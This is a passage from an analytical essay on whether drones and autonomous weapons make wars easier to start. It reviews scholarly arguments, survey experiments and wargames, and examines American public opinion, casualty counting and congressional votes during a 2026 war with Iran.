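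Sauer and Schörnig accept that a government owes its troops the best protection available. But they argue that this protection also removes a reason to stay out of wars of choice, so leaders will back missions they would otherwise have rejected. Their example is Libya in 2011, where the Obama administration cited the safety of American forces to explain why it did not need a vote in Congress. The case shows that safety helped a president continue a war, but it is weaker evidence that drones helped start one, because crewed aircraft did most of the bombing and their pilots were fairly safe too.

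Other critics were concerned about individual strikes. The political scientist Daniel Brunstetter, quoted in UC Irvine's *The moral case for drones* (2012), feared that drones were becoming "a default strategy to be used almost anywhere", although just war theory allows force only as a last resort. Rudolf, in *Killing by Drones*, argued that without drones the United States probably would not have sent teams to arrest or kill its targets in Yemen. Providence (2016) made a similar claim about Obama's use of armed drones in several countries. These claims are plausible, but nobody can observe what Obama would have done without drones. Even if presidents use drones against suspects they would not have risked commandos to kill, they may be no more willing than before to invade a country.

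### The same argument about AI

Grey and Segerie (2025) extend the argument to autonomous weapons in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They write that when armies need soldiers, casualties create political barriers to war. Citing Simmons-Edler and colleagues, they add that studies show countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can use autonomous systems instead of troops. No country has yet fought a war with autonomous weapons in place of its troops, so the second claim can only be inferred from theory, experiments and experience with drones.

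The size of the effect also depends on how strong the barrier to war was to begin with. Machines don't change the decision of a government that would have gone to war anyway. They should matter most where a leader wants a war, the stakes are low and voters are already doubtful.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more extreme scenario in which governments promote war between drones as a way to save lives and money, until tens of millions of drones guard the borders between hostile states. Leaders program them to retaliate, partly to look tough. When the retaliation proves excessive, leaders find it hard to undo and fear looking weak to their own citizens. The conflicts multiply until they kill almost everyone. Casualty aversion helps explain why these governments adopt drones, but the catastrophe comes from automated retaliation that leaders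 fail to stop, which could also happen between governments that never cared about losing soldiers. Public opinion in this scenario also pushes leaders to keep fighting, as it sometimes has in wars between people.

### Do drones ease war for other reasons?

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci doubts that safety explains why drones make force easier to use. In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* (2017), he points out that drones could reduce a country's casualties and also make war more likely without the first effect causing the second.

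Di Nucci's main evidence is Obama's May 2013 speech defending drone strikes in Pakistan. Obama warned that sending troops or crewed aircraft instead could make the United States look like an occupying army and set off an international crisis. His concern was how other countries would react, not American deaths. Di Nucci adds that local authorities may find drones easier to accept, that journalists find drone operations harder to cover, and that some of the usual laws and procedures do not apply to them.

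Di Nucci concedes that a speech is weak evidence of a president's reasons. Few presidents would say publicly that they chose a weapon because soldiers' deaths would lose them votes. Some of the political reasons Di Nucci gives also depend on soldiers' safety, as the legal argument over Libya did. A drone is less likely to cause an international crisis partly because there is no pilot for the enemy to capture or kill.

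The effect of new policies would depend on why drones make it easier for governments to use force. If it is mainly because drone strikes are secret and escape the usual rules, better reporting and tighter laws could restore much of the restraint while keeping soldiers safe. If the cause is soldiers' safety, those measures would help less, because informed voters might not object.

Di Nucci also suggests that drones might make war easier for a country while leading to more of its own people being killed overall. Enemies who cannot reach its soldiers may attack its civilians, and voters may link a bombing at home to a drone campaign abroad less readily than they link a soldier's death to the war. He claims only that the usual arguments do not rule this out, and offers no evidence that it has happened.

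### The case for keeping soldiers safe

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that if a mission is justified, a government has a duty to use drones where they would do the job as well, because it is wrong to order people to take unnecessary deadly risks. It would be strange to treat soldiers' safety as a drawback because it leaves leaders less restrained, since the same reasoning might also justify taking away soldiers' body armour and field hospitals.

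David Cortright, a critic of drones, answered a similar charge in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012). He objected to weakening the moral and political limits on force, not to keeping soldiers safe. A government could in principle preserve those limits by other means. His position is sensible, although those other means have not worked very well so far.

A hypothetical country fights one war per decade, losing 1,000 soldiers and killing 10,000 people. It then replaces most of its soldiers with machines and loses only 50 per war, but fights three wars per decade instead of one. Its own deaths fall from 1,000 to 150 per decade, while deaths on the other side rise from 10,000 to 30,000. Critics worry that its voters would have reason to be pleased with this result. If the machines led to no additional wars, the change would be good for everyone, so the disagreement is partly about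 how many more wars they would cause.

Whether a lower threshold for going to war is bad also depends on the war. According to Di Nucci, Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argue that it would be good for humanitarian interventions. They blame fear of casualties for the Clinton administration's decision to stay out of Rwanda during the 1994 genocide, and for some of the failings of the Kosovo war. Di Nucci accepts their reasoning but asks whether the good interventions would make up for the other wars that drones made possible. In Rwanda, moreover, the killers were spread across the country and often used machetes, and an aircraft overhead could have done little to protect people hiding in a church.

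Unmanned weapons can also make it easier to avoid a war. After Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Trump would probably have found it harder to hold back if a pilot had died.

### Gartzke on wars between machines

The political scientist Gartzke (2019) argues in *Blood and robots* that a war fought by machines often would not settle the dispute, whereas the argument so far has assumed that war does. He starts from Fearon's view that states fight when they disagree about who would win or how much each side would endure. Fighting ends the disagreement by revealing the answers. A battle between machines reveals whose machines are better, but it reveals little about how much each side would endure, because both sides built the machines so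 that they would be losing something they could spare.

Gartzke first considers a war in which only one side has machines. Sending machines may suggest that a government does not care enough to risk people. The weaker side can reach few enemy soldiers, and it gains little by destroying machines that the stronger side can replace. It can give up or attack people elsewhere, such as the stronger side's leaders, allies and civilians. Sauer and Schörnig likewise warn that drones may invite terrorist attacks.

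If both sides have machines, the war might go as follows:

1. A's machines destroy B's. B now knows that A has the better army, but it has lost only equipment.
2. A demands a concession. If B cares little about the issue, it agrees and the war is over. Otherwise it refuses and starts building more machines.
3. A bombs B's factories. This keeps B from rearming, but B can still refuse.
4. To change B's mind, A has to threaten something that B values more than machines, and that usually means people.
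5. B can reason the same way. Once its machines are losing, it does better by attacking something else, including A's civilians.

The two sides could agree in advance to accept the result of the machines' battle, but the losing side would have a strong reason to cheat. Gartzke compares such an agreement to an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight a simulated war by computer, and the citizens it lists as dead report to be killed.

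Gartzke's main historical example is the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Britain and the United States hoped that bombers would spare them another war in the trenches. When precise attacks on military targets failed, they turned to killing civilians in very large numbers. Part of the problem was inaccurate bombing, which modern weapons have largely solved. But he argues that inaccuracy was not the whole problem, because Japan had lost most of its fleet and much of its industry and fought on until the atomic bombs. The Soviet Union also declared war on Japan that week, so the bombs may not have been the only reason Japan surrendered.

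The argument is strongest when the winner needs the loser's consent. In 1991, weeks of bombing did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait, but a ground army then drove his forces out in about four days. An army of machines that could do the same would not need the loser's consent. Gartzke expects cheap ground robots to make military occupation practical again, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that a beaten side can refuse to give in. A population with an enemy's armed robots in its streets might submit without a massacre, though it would clearly face the threat of one.

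Losing machines can also hurt a government more than Gartzke suggests. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the advantage in modern war increasingly goes to whoever can keep destroying expensive equipment with cheap weapons. Replacing thousands of machines every month would strain a government's budget, and its opponent could infer something about its resolve from its willingness to keep paying. Such a war would favour resource-rich actors over determined ones. Gartzke accepts that machine losses carry information if they are large compared with the stakes, but he expects them to matter less than deaths.

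He is less clear about whether there would be more wars. He predicts that conflict will become more frequent as governments lose less by fighting, but later writes that automation should mainly move it to new places. The weaker side should give in where everyone knows the side with machines would win, while governments will start to use force in places they once thought too unimportant. The second prediction fits Fearon's model better, because in that model a known advantage leads to concessions, and wars happen where the outcome or the opponent's resolve is in doubt.

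Attacking civilians may also fail. Gartzke suggests that a government fighting with machines might quit after fairly modest harm to its people, since it may have cared little about the war. He cites the American withdrawal from Somalia, but most Americans wanted to leave before 18 soldiers died there. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, rallied Americans behind a war in Afghanistan. A weaker side that kills civilians could convince voters that a war they had barely noticed was necessary.

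## What drone strikes and surveys on AI weapons show

In 1995 the United States lost two aircraft to enemy fire over Bosnia. The pilot of one, Scott O'Grady, hid from hostile forces for six days until rescuers reached him, and his ordeal became a major news story. The other was a Predator, a remotely piloted reconnaissance aircraft, and its loss attracted little attention.

Since 2001 the United States has used armed drones to attack people in at least seven countries. These attacks are the nearest thing yet to a test of what voters and leaders do when using force puts none of their own soldiers in danger. The test is imperfect because a drone can bomb a house but cannot search it or hold a town.

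### Drones, planes or paratroopers

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, used experiments to measure how much support an attack gains when no American can get hurt. In one, participants read a mock news story in which al Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and planned to attack Americans. The researchers randomly varied whether the United States would respond with missiles from drones, bombs from piloted aircraft, or paratroopers. The drone story said that no American personnel would be at risk, while the story about piloted aircraft said that the militants probably had no weapons that could hit the planes. A representative sample of 1,000 American adults took part, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,202 people recruited online.

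Both groups preferred drones to paratroopers, though not by much. In the representative sample, the odds that someone would give the attack the fullest support were 28 per cent lower if it used paratroopers instead of drones. If half the public would definitely launch the drone strike, for example, about 42 per cent would definitely send the paratroopers. Support did not differ reliably between drones and piloted aircraft. The gain in support comes from keeping soldiers off the ground. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft changes little, apparently because Americans already regard bombing as safe after decades in which the United States has lost very few pilots.

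Safety is the most likely reason for the preference. Participants expected more military casualties from the paratroopers, but they thought all three kinds of attack were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. The stories had described the drones as safe, so participants may partly have been repeating what they had just read. Walsh and Schulzke reply that they found the same preference in another experiment that left out this information.

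Besides putting fewer troops at risk, a drone strike is over sooner than a landing by paratroopers and seems less likely to turn into an occupation, which may explain some of its popularity. But the experiment may understate how much safety matters in a long war. It measured support before anyone had died, so it could not measure the later decline in support that Mueller found, much of which a government fighting with machines would avoid.

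### Safety matters most when the stakes are low

Another experiment by Walsh and Schulzke varied the purpose of the attack as well as the weapon. It had 12 versions, each read by roughly 300 people. The United States would attack in Yemen to do one of four things:

- kill terrorists who were planning attacks on Americans
- stop the Yemeni government from firing missiles at oil tankers
- save a friendly government from rebels
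- stop the Yemeni army from massacring ethnic minorities

For the last three purposes, using ground troops instead of drones lowered approval by 15 to 20 percentage points. For counterterrorism, it lowered approval by only about half as much. People were also more willing to send troops against terrorists than to send drones for any other purpose. The mission to stop massacres, which involved bombing an army's bases, had the least support. Famine relief had been popular in earlier polls, but it involved protecting food deliveries, which is a very different task.

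These results matter for wars of choice, because soldiers' safety made the most difference when people felt least threatened. Walsh and Schulzke call the effect modest and think it would change a country's decision about whether to fight only when opinion is closely divided. Opinion is often that close. In Eichenberg's polls, Americans were almost evenly split over changing or propping up a foreign government, so a shift of 15 points either way would produce a clear majority or a clear minority in favour. Using drones would not end opposition, though, since between 20 and 40 per cent of participants, depending on the purpose, opposed even the drone strikes.

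### Do drones make people ignore the alternatives?

According to the moral hazard argument, people who risk nothing by attacking should care less whether another method would achieve the same aim. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about American forces helping Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. Half the participants read that the secretary of defense had found the decision easy because the alternatives were unlikely to work, and the other half that he had found it difficult because they were likely to work.

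Good alternatives reduced support by 10 to 20 points whichever type of force the story described. If drones made people careless, the alternatives should have reduced support for sending troops but not for sending drones. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones do not create a moral hazard among the public.

Their test supports a narrower conclusion. The alternatives in the story, dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops and flying in more Iraqi troops, still involved fighting but left it to Iraqis. People who chose them may have wanted someone else to do the fighting rather than less of it. The experiment also provides little evidence about leaders, who decide whether to attack and may be more tempted than voters by a weapon that carries little political risk.

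### What people expect from an accurate weapon

Drones can watch a target for hours, and their missiles are fairly precise. Governments cite these features to defend drone strikes, but they also give people reason to expect that civilians will survive. In 2013 Walsh and Schulzke asked people about a planned attack on insurgents who were hiding near homes in Pakistan. Participants read different accounts of how many civilians similar attacks had killed. They then learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians.

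| Planned attack | Civilians among those killed in similar attacks | Change in satisfaction on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate missiles from a drone | 3% | −0.63 |
| Accurate missiles from a piloted aircraft | 3% | −0.59 |
| Bombs from high altitude | 35% | +0.09 |
| Bombs from high altitude, with a worse record | 50% | +0.09 |

The outcome was the same in every version, but only people who had read about accurate weapons became less satisfied. The explanation draws on research into counterfactual thinking, which finds that people regret a bad result more when they can easily imagine a better one. It is easier to imagine a drone's operator seeing the civilians and waiting than to imagine a better result from an old-fashioned bomb, which wind or cloud can send off course.

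Disappointment was about as strong when a piloted aircraft fired the accurate missiles, so the promise of accuracy caused it, not the absence of a pilot. But people wanted to pay the victims' families around $30,000 on average after the drone strike, and roughly $3,000 to $4,000 less after the equally accurate strike by a piloted aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that people give less weight to civilians when their own side faces even a slight risk.

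Accurate weapons could still increase support for a government overall, despite these results. People who had read about them were much more favourable to the attack beforehand, so their support could drop more. Those who had read that half the dead in similar attacks were civilians learned little they didn't already expect. Promising accuracy raises support before an attack, but the government loses some of that support if the attack goes wrong, so whether it gains overall depends on how often attacks go wrong.

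A government can also lose support by using an accurate weapon carelessly. In a later experiment about drone strikes, people cared more about whether planners were confident of avoiding civilians than about whether the insurgents had attacked the United States.

### When the enemy shoots down a machine

Surveys about starting an attack don't show what happens when the other side fights back. To study this, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, had 28 people with military experience play out a crisis in seven teams, each acting as an American planning staff. In the scenario, the fictional country Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a piloted plane, lost with its four crew members, for the other three. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

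None of the teams that had lost a drone recommended an attack on Katunia, while all three that had lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for future flights and shows of force. One of them concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players on the drone teams joked about the loss, while those on the other teams talked about retaliation and bringing home the bodies.

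Seven teams is a very small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. If three particular teams would have recommended an attack whatever they had lost, a random draw would give the piloted plane to exactly those three only 1 time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who favoured a harsher response to the loss of a piloted aircraft even when rescuers had saved the pilot. Presidents answer to voters and decide about real wars, so they may not react as these officers did.

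Three of the four drone teams worried that the loss made them look weak, and one threatened to use force if Katunia shot down another drone. Repeated losses might therefore exhaust a government's patience, especially if it has few drones to spare. Lin-Greenberg also warns that a government which expects no retaliation may be more willing to shoot drones down. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* gives a recent example of drones and crewed aircraft being treated differently. NATO countries have typically tried to shoot down Russian drones over their territory, but they only intercepted the three Russian fighter jets that entered Estonian airspace in September 2025.

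Two incidents in 2015 come close to a natural experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. About a month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) describes how Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacked a Turkish supply convoy and announced sanctions. The same two governments were involved both times, which rules out many other explanations for Russia's stronger response to the second incident. But the jet was also the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in a few weeks, and Russia's leaders may have felt they could not ignore another.

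### Iran and the Global Hawk, 2019

In the best-known case, Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone, an RQ-4 Global Hawk, on 20 June 2019. The World (2022) notes that the incident could easily have started a wider war, since the aircraft was valuable and tensions had been rising since President Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement.

Trump called off the strike, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead. The drone had cost about $130 million, but Trump stressed that nobody had been on board and said that a crew "would have made a big, big difference". Lin-Greenberg treats this as evidence that leaders care much more about losing people than about losing expensive equipment.

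Trump's statement is good evidence because presidents seldom make the comparison so plainly. But he may also have had other reasons to avoid a war, and the lack of a pilot gave him a convenient public explanation. The case also shows how uncertain restraint can be, since the United States came close to killing people in retaliation for the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

The United States might not have made the flight with a crew. If it was willing to fly near Iran only because it could send a drone, then the drone made the confrontation possible as well as easier to end.

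### More confrontations, but milder ones

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that leaders send drones on missions they would not have risked a crew on, but retaliate less when they lose a drone. Schleusener quotes the book's summary of the result as "more but milder conflicts".

In 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. The crisis that followed wrecked a summit between President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone, because neither government would have wanted to mention the shootdown.

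Whether drones make war less likely depends on how much they reduce the risk of each mission and how many more missions countries fly. Suppose a country flies ten crewed missions a year near a rival, and one in ten leads to a serious clash. It then switches to drones, and one mission in 25 leads to a clash. If it still flies ten missions, it can expect 0.4 clashes a year instead of one. If it flies 30, it can expect 1.2, which is more than before even though each mission is safer. The wargames support the claim that losing a drone causes less escalation than losing a crewed aircraft, but they do not measure how often missions lead to clashes or how many more a country would fly, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim that drones prevent war.

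UNIDIR (2023), a United Nations research institute, is more worried, and warns that armed drones could worsen or even cause crises between states. A government that carries out a deadly drone strike may regard it as minor, but the government whose people were attacked may not. Lin-Greenberg's best evidence concerns the loss of unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, where nobody died on either side, so it is less informative about how a state responds to a drone strike on its own soldiers.

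Commanders do not always prefer machines, either. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times (2019), in *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?*, that sending an unmanned aircraft often makes sense when it can do the same job as a crewed one. Yet players in the wargames sometimes chose a crewed bomber to show the enemy that they were willing to put people at risk. This choice fits Gartzke's argument that a government that sends only machines may appear not to care very much.

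### Years of strikes, but no invasions

American drone strikes in Pakistan, where the United States was not officially at war, show how long a government can use force abroad when its own people are safe. Before 2008 the United States had never launched more than about four strikes in a year. It then began to attack groups of armed men who behaved like militants, even when it did not know their names, and launched about 36 strikes in 2008 and about 120 in 2010. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, cited by Walsh and Schulzke, counted around 421 strikes since 2004, which killed roughly 2,500 to 4,000 people.

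President Barack Obama oversaw most of these strikes, although he had campaigned on bringing troops home from Iraq. The surveys suggest this was politically possible because, although Democrats were less willing than Republicans to use force, both preferred drones to ground troops. Complaints in Pakistan about civilian deaths did have some effect. The United States adopted tighter rules in 2012, and the number of strikes fell to 48 that year.

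A long campaign of strikes is still very different from an invasion. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun argued that drones would make small wars much easier to start but major wars less likely. Walsh and Schulzke doubt that drones have much effect on how often wars happen, because leaders can fight without public approval and drones add only limited support. America's largest recent wars did not depend on drones, which supports their view. In October and November 2001, Predators fired only about 40 missiles in Afghanistan, while piloted aircraft carried out more than 6,500 strikes. Two years later, the United States invaded Iraq with a large ground army.

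Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh is a harder case for the sceptics. Azerbaijan relied heavily on drones, which may have made its leaders more confident of winning. But it also sent infantry to take the territory, and thousands of soldiers died on each side, so its leaders were clearly willing to accept some casualties.

The record of drones is therefore weak evidence about machines that could replace an army. Drones have not greatly reduced the number of soldiers an invasion would kill, because soldiers still have to take and hold the ground, so it is hardly surprising that drones have not led to many more invasions. If ground robots could do that work, a government's choice would be more like the one between drones and paratroopers, where soldiers' safety did change people's minds.

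### Public opinion on military AI

Autonomous weapons could also meet a kind of opposition that drones avoid, because people may object to a machine deciding whom to kill. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7:

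| | The system gives information or advice | The system has a larger role, but people can remain in control | The system acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not lethal** | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

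The last of these received the least support in every country. Removing human control also reduced support more for lethal systems than for non-lethal ones. Still, most publics did not reject the autonomous weapon, whose average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89.

The question described a defensive system, so it may have received a higher rating than many real weapons would. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people would object more to a weapon sent to attack. The wording could also have lowered the rating, because this was the only item that described the destruction of enemy units, and some people may have reacted to the killing as well as to the lack of human control.

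General attitudes to technology explained support for military AI better than moral objections did. People who thought AI would benefit society were much more supportive of its military uses, and people who favoured a strong military were somewhat more supportive. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no effect on support across the six uses together, but it clearly lowered support for the autonomous weapon. Surprisingly, people who worried about the risks of AI were slightly more supportive, possibly because they thought their country would need AI weapons if its rivals had them.

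Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people within the same country. Support was generally higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe, although people in China may be less willing to criticize their military in a survey.

Jungherr and colleagues asked whether these uses were appropriate, not whether people would support a war. Someone could dislike autonomous weapons and still prefer sending them to sending a relative. A direct test would describe the same war to everyone and vary only whether it is fought by soldiers, machines with remote operators, or machines that choose their own targets. It would also need to tell respondents about losses and setbacks as the war went on, because support at the start is weak evidence of support three years later.

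For now, the drone experiments suggest that keeping soldiers out of danger raises support, especially for wars of choice, while the survey suggests that giving up human control lowers it. A government can often keep its soldiers just as safe without giving up that control by having an operator far from the fighting approve each attack, which the public finds easier to accept. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States reportedly used AI to help select targets for air strikes, one of the uses that the nine publics surveyed tolerated more readily. Unease about autonomous weapons may therefore affect how governments use machines in war more than whether they use them.

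## The costs that remain when few soldiers die

By October 2003, seven months into the Iraq War, about 300 Americans had died and most of the public still supported the war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and eight months later the official count of American military deaths was 23. Yet the war with Iran never had majority support, and by November most Americans wanted Congress to end it.

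Voters can evidently turn against a war that kills few of their own soldiers. The Iran case helps show what else makes people oppose a war, and whether their opposition can stop it. It does not show how they would judge a war between machines, because tens of thousands of American troops were within range of Iranian missiles.

### A war that stopped and started

The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and more than 40 other leaders. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April, but the United States began a naval blockade of Iran within a week. Both sides signed an interim deal in mid-June.

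The deal lasted about three weeks. Toropin (2026) recounts in *U.S. troops killed recently were moved from the Iran war death toll* that Iran struck three merchant ships in the strait on 7 July. American forces then bombed Iran nightly for almost two weeks, and Iran attacked neighbouring countries that host American troops. After a pause of about a month, the United States struck again on 30 August.

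By early December the United States was relying mainly on its blockade, which had turned back or redirected at least 163 ships. On 4 December Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. President Donald Trump argued that the blockade was working well enough that the United States needed neither new strikes nor a deal.

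### No rally

Presidents often become more popular when a crisis begins. Jimmy Carter's approval, for example, rose by 26 points after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, reviewed polls from the first two months of the 2026 war and found no rally that reached a majority. Trump's approval fell from 41 per cent just before the war to 39 per cent by 7 April.

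The main poll results follow. The last figure is from Lange (2026), *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*.

| Poll | Question | Against the war | For the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 28 February–2 March | Approve of the military action? | 50% | 50% |
| Pew, 16–22 March | Wrong or right decision to use force? | 59% | 38% |
| ABC/Washington Post, late April | Mistake or the right thing? | 61% | 36% |
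| Quinnipiac, late July | Oppose or support the war? | 60% | 30% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November | Should Congress pass a law to end it? | 71% | – |

These questions differ too much to form a trend. Quinnipiac offers a better comparison because it tracked support over time. Its polls recorded a fall from 40 per cent in early March to 30 per cent in late July. That rate of decline is normal for a war, but support started unusually low.

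### How many casualties?

The official toll was 21 dead and 865 wounded in early October. Frank (2026) reported in *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23* that it had risen to 23 dead by the end of the month. Enemy fire killed 11 of them. The other 12 deaths were "nonhostile", including six in the crash of a refuelling tanker in Iraq.

The Pentagon's count has been hard to follow. On 21 July its casualty website listed 18 dead and 482 wounded. A day later it listed 14 dead and 420 wounded, after removing four soldiers who had died that month. A spokesman blamed a "temporary data disruption". The Pentagon then listed the four deaths under a new heading, "Overseas Operations", which covered casualties since 7 July. An unnamed government official told The Intercept (2026) that the new method was "designed to obscure the count".

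In September the Washington Post found four more deaths in the region than the Pentagon had listed. Nieberg's *How the Pentagon counts — and leaves out — troops killed in war* (2026) describes this discrepancy as part of a longer dispute. A July letter from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly (2026) asked how many injuries commanders had kept from the public because the injured person returned to duty quickly. Some of the later increases in the toll came from better counting. When it rose to 21, officials said that the two additional deaths had occurred earlier and that they were trying to include every death in the region, according to JC Post's *Pentagon raises official U.S. death toll during the Iran war* (2026). One was a National Guard officer who had died of a medical problem in Kuwait in March.

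The missing deaths make little difference to the comparison with earlier wars. Even if the true toll were twice the official one, it would be far below the roughly 1,500 deaths at which support for the Iraq War fell below half. Leaving out the wounded matters more, since there were almost 80 of them for each soldier killed by enemy fire.

On Mueller's evidence, casualties cannot explain the low level of support. His equations for Korea and Vietnam give 74 and 79 per cent support at 500 casualties, the official total on 21 July, but Quinnipiac found 30 per cent a week later. Casualties could explain some of the later decline, however. On Mueller's curve, support falls by 10 points when casualties grow by a factor of between four and five, and they may well have grown that much between early March and late July.

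### Why the war was unpopular

News reports mostly blamed fuel prices. With the strait closed, oil rose above $100 a barrel. By late spring, American consumer prices were 3.8 per cent higher than a year before, which wiped out a year of real wage gains, according to Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* (2026). In an early May survey, 86 per cent of Americans said the war had been bad for the cost of living.

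But much of the opposition came before the price rises could have done much harm. In polls taken soon after the first strikes, opponents already outnumbered supporters by an average of 48 to 43 per cent. Some people may have expected expensive fuel, but Ramsay and Gallagher found that majorities had other objections from the start. Prices better explain the rise in opposition to 58 per cent by May.

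Many Americans didn't know what the war was for. In early March, 62 per cent said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons, and 59 per cent said Iran had not posed an imminent military threat. A month later, 57 per cent said they did not understand Trump's objectives well. This fits the research on purpose and expected success, because people who don't know a war's aims can hardly judge whether they are worth fighting for or likely to be achieved. In the first days, 56 per cent already thought a long conflict was likely.

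Trump had not asked Congress to authorize the war, and about 60 per cent of Americans thought he should have. The lack of authorization probably mattered less than that figure suggests. People who dislike a war have an obvious reason to want a vote on it, and when another survey described a war powers resolution in more detail, only 51 per cent supported it and 44 per cent opposed it. Congress had not authorized the invasions of Grenada and Panama either, and both were popular.

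Partisanship explains much of public opinion on the war. In April, 89 per cent of Democrats opposed the war, compared with 20 per cent of Republicans. Support in the war's first days was also close to Trump's approval rating, which is consistent with people judging the war by the president who started it. Support was a few points lower when survey questions named Trump.

Even so, dislike of Trump cannot fully explain opposition to the war. Two-thirds of independents opposed it, as did a quarter of those who voted for Trump in 2024. By the summer the war was less popular than the president, whose approval was about 36 per cent in mid-August, while the latest Quinnipiac poll put support for the war at 30 per cent. People were not simply following Democratic leaders either. Those leaders criticized the war but said little about how they would handle Iran, and only about a third of Americans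 trusted the Democrats more on the issue.

Support was therefore probably low at first because people distrusted Trump and were confused about his aims, and it then fell further because of fuel prices and the lack of progress. No poll can separate these causes cleanly, because someone who distrusts a president will also be quicker to say that his plan is unclear.

### Signs that losses still mattered

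Americans were much more opposed to a ground war than to an air war. In late March, an AP-NORC poll asked about several kinds of military action:

- Air strikes on military targets: 33 per cent in favour, 39 per cent opposed.
- Strikes to kill Iranian leaders: 31 per cent in favour, 39 per cent opposed.
- Ground troops to fight Iran: 12 per cent in favour, 62 per cent opposed.

Other polls found between 60 and 78 per cent of respondents against sending ground troops. Some of this opposition may have come from fear of a long occupation rather than fear of deaths, though the two are hard to separate. AP-NORC also listed ground troops last, so respondents who had just accepted air strikes may have used that item to set a limit.

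The small death toll may itself be a result of casualty aversion. If Trump and his advisers avoided a ground invasion partly because they expected voters to punish them for the resulting deaths, then the fear of losses shaped the war before many soldiers had died. The 23 deaths do not show that Americans would have put up with 2,000.

Trump's approval had been flat for months but began to fall again in late July, after Iranian missiles and drones killed three soldiers at a base in Jordan and a fourth died in Iraq. The timing suggests the deaths mattered, but the peace deal had also collapsed and American forces were bombing Iran again. At the rate found in the Afghan surveys, the three deaths in Jordan would have raised support for withdrawal by about 2.4 points, a change too small for an ordinary national poll to detect reliably.

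If the official who spoke to The Intercept was right that the Pentagon obscured the count, the Pentagon also thought that a toll of 18 could do political damage. Officials who believed the public cared only about petrol prices would have had no reason to obscure it. The Pentagon denied hiding anything.

### Congress, the midterms and the veto

In June both chambers of Congress voted to end the Iran war. The House passed a war powers resolution by 215 votes to 208, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. The Senate followed on 23 June, voting 50 to 48 at its tenth attempt (ABC13 Houston, *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution*, 2026). According to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026), it was the first time both chambers had directed a president to withdraw from hostilities under the 1973 law. The resolution was largely symbolic, and Trump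 called the vote "meaningless".

The senators voted a few days after the interim deal, when there was little fighting to stop. A month later American aircraft were bombing Iran again, and the Senate blocked a similar measure by 49 to 47, as Geo News' *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026) reported. A difference of two or three votes could reflect absences as much as changed minds. Still, senators seem to have found it easier to vote against the war when their vote was unlikely to interrupt a military operation.

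In September, opponents of the war passed another resolution in the House by 220 to 204, 63 votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

In November the Republicans lost control of Congress. Trump acknowledged that unhappiness about the Iran war had contributed to the defeat, but he insisted that he had won the war and that it would continue (Zengerle, 2026, *Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*). The war was probably not the only cause, since a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters had other complaints.

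Bush had also lost Congress during an unpopular war and kept fighting, though about 3,000 Americans had died in Iraq by then. So the small number of deaths in the Iran war doesn't explain why opposition failed to end it. Neither president could run again, and both could veto bills. Voters may have influenced Trump's shift from bombing to relying on a blockade, but there were also military reasons for it.

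### Paying for the war

Congress has more power over money than over troops already in action, because a president can veto a law ordering him to stop a war but not Congress's refusal to pay for it. Trump asked for an extra $67 billion for the war and an increase in the annual defence budget from about $950 billion to $1.5 trillion. The government's funding was due to expire on 11 December, and Democrats proposed cutting off money for the war even before the new Congress took office.

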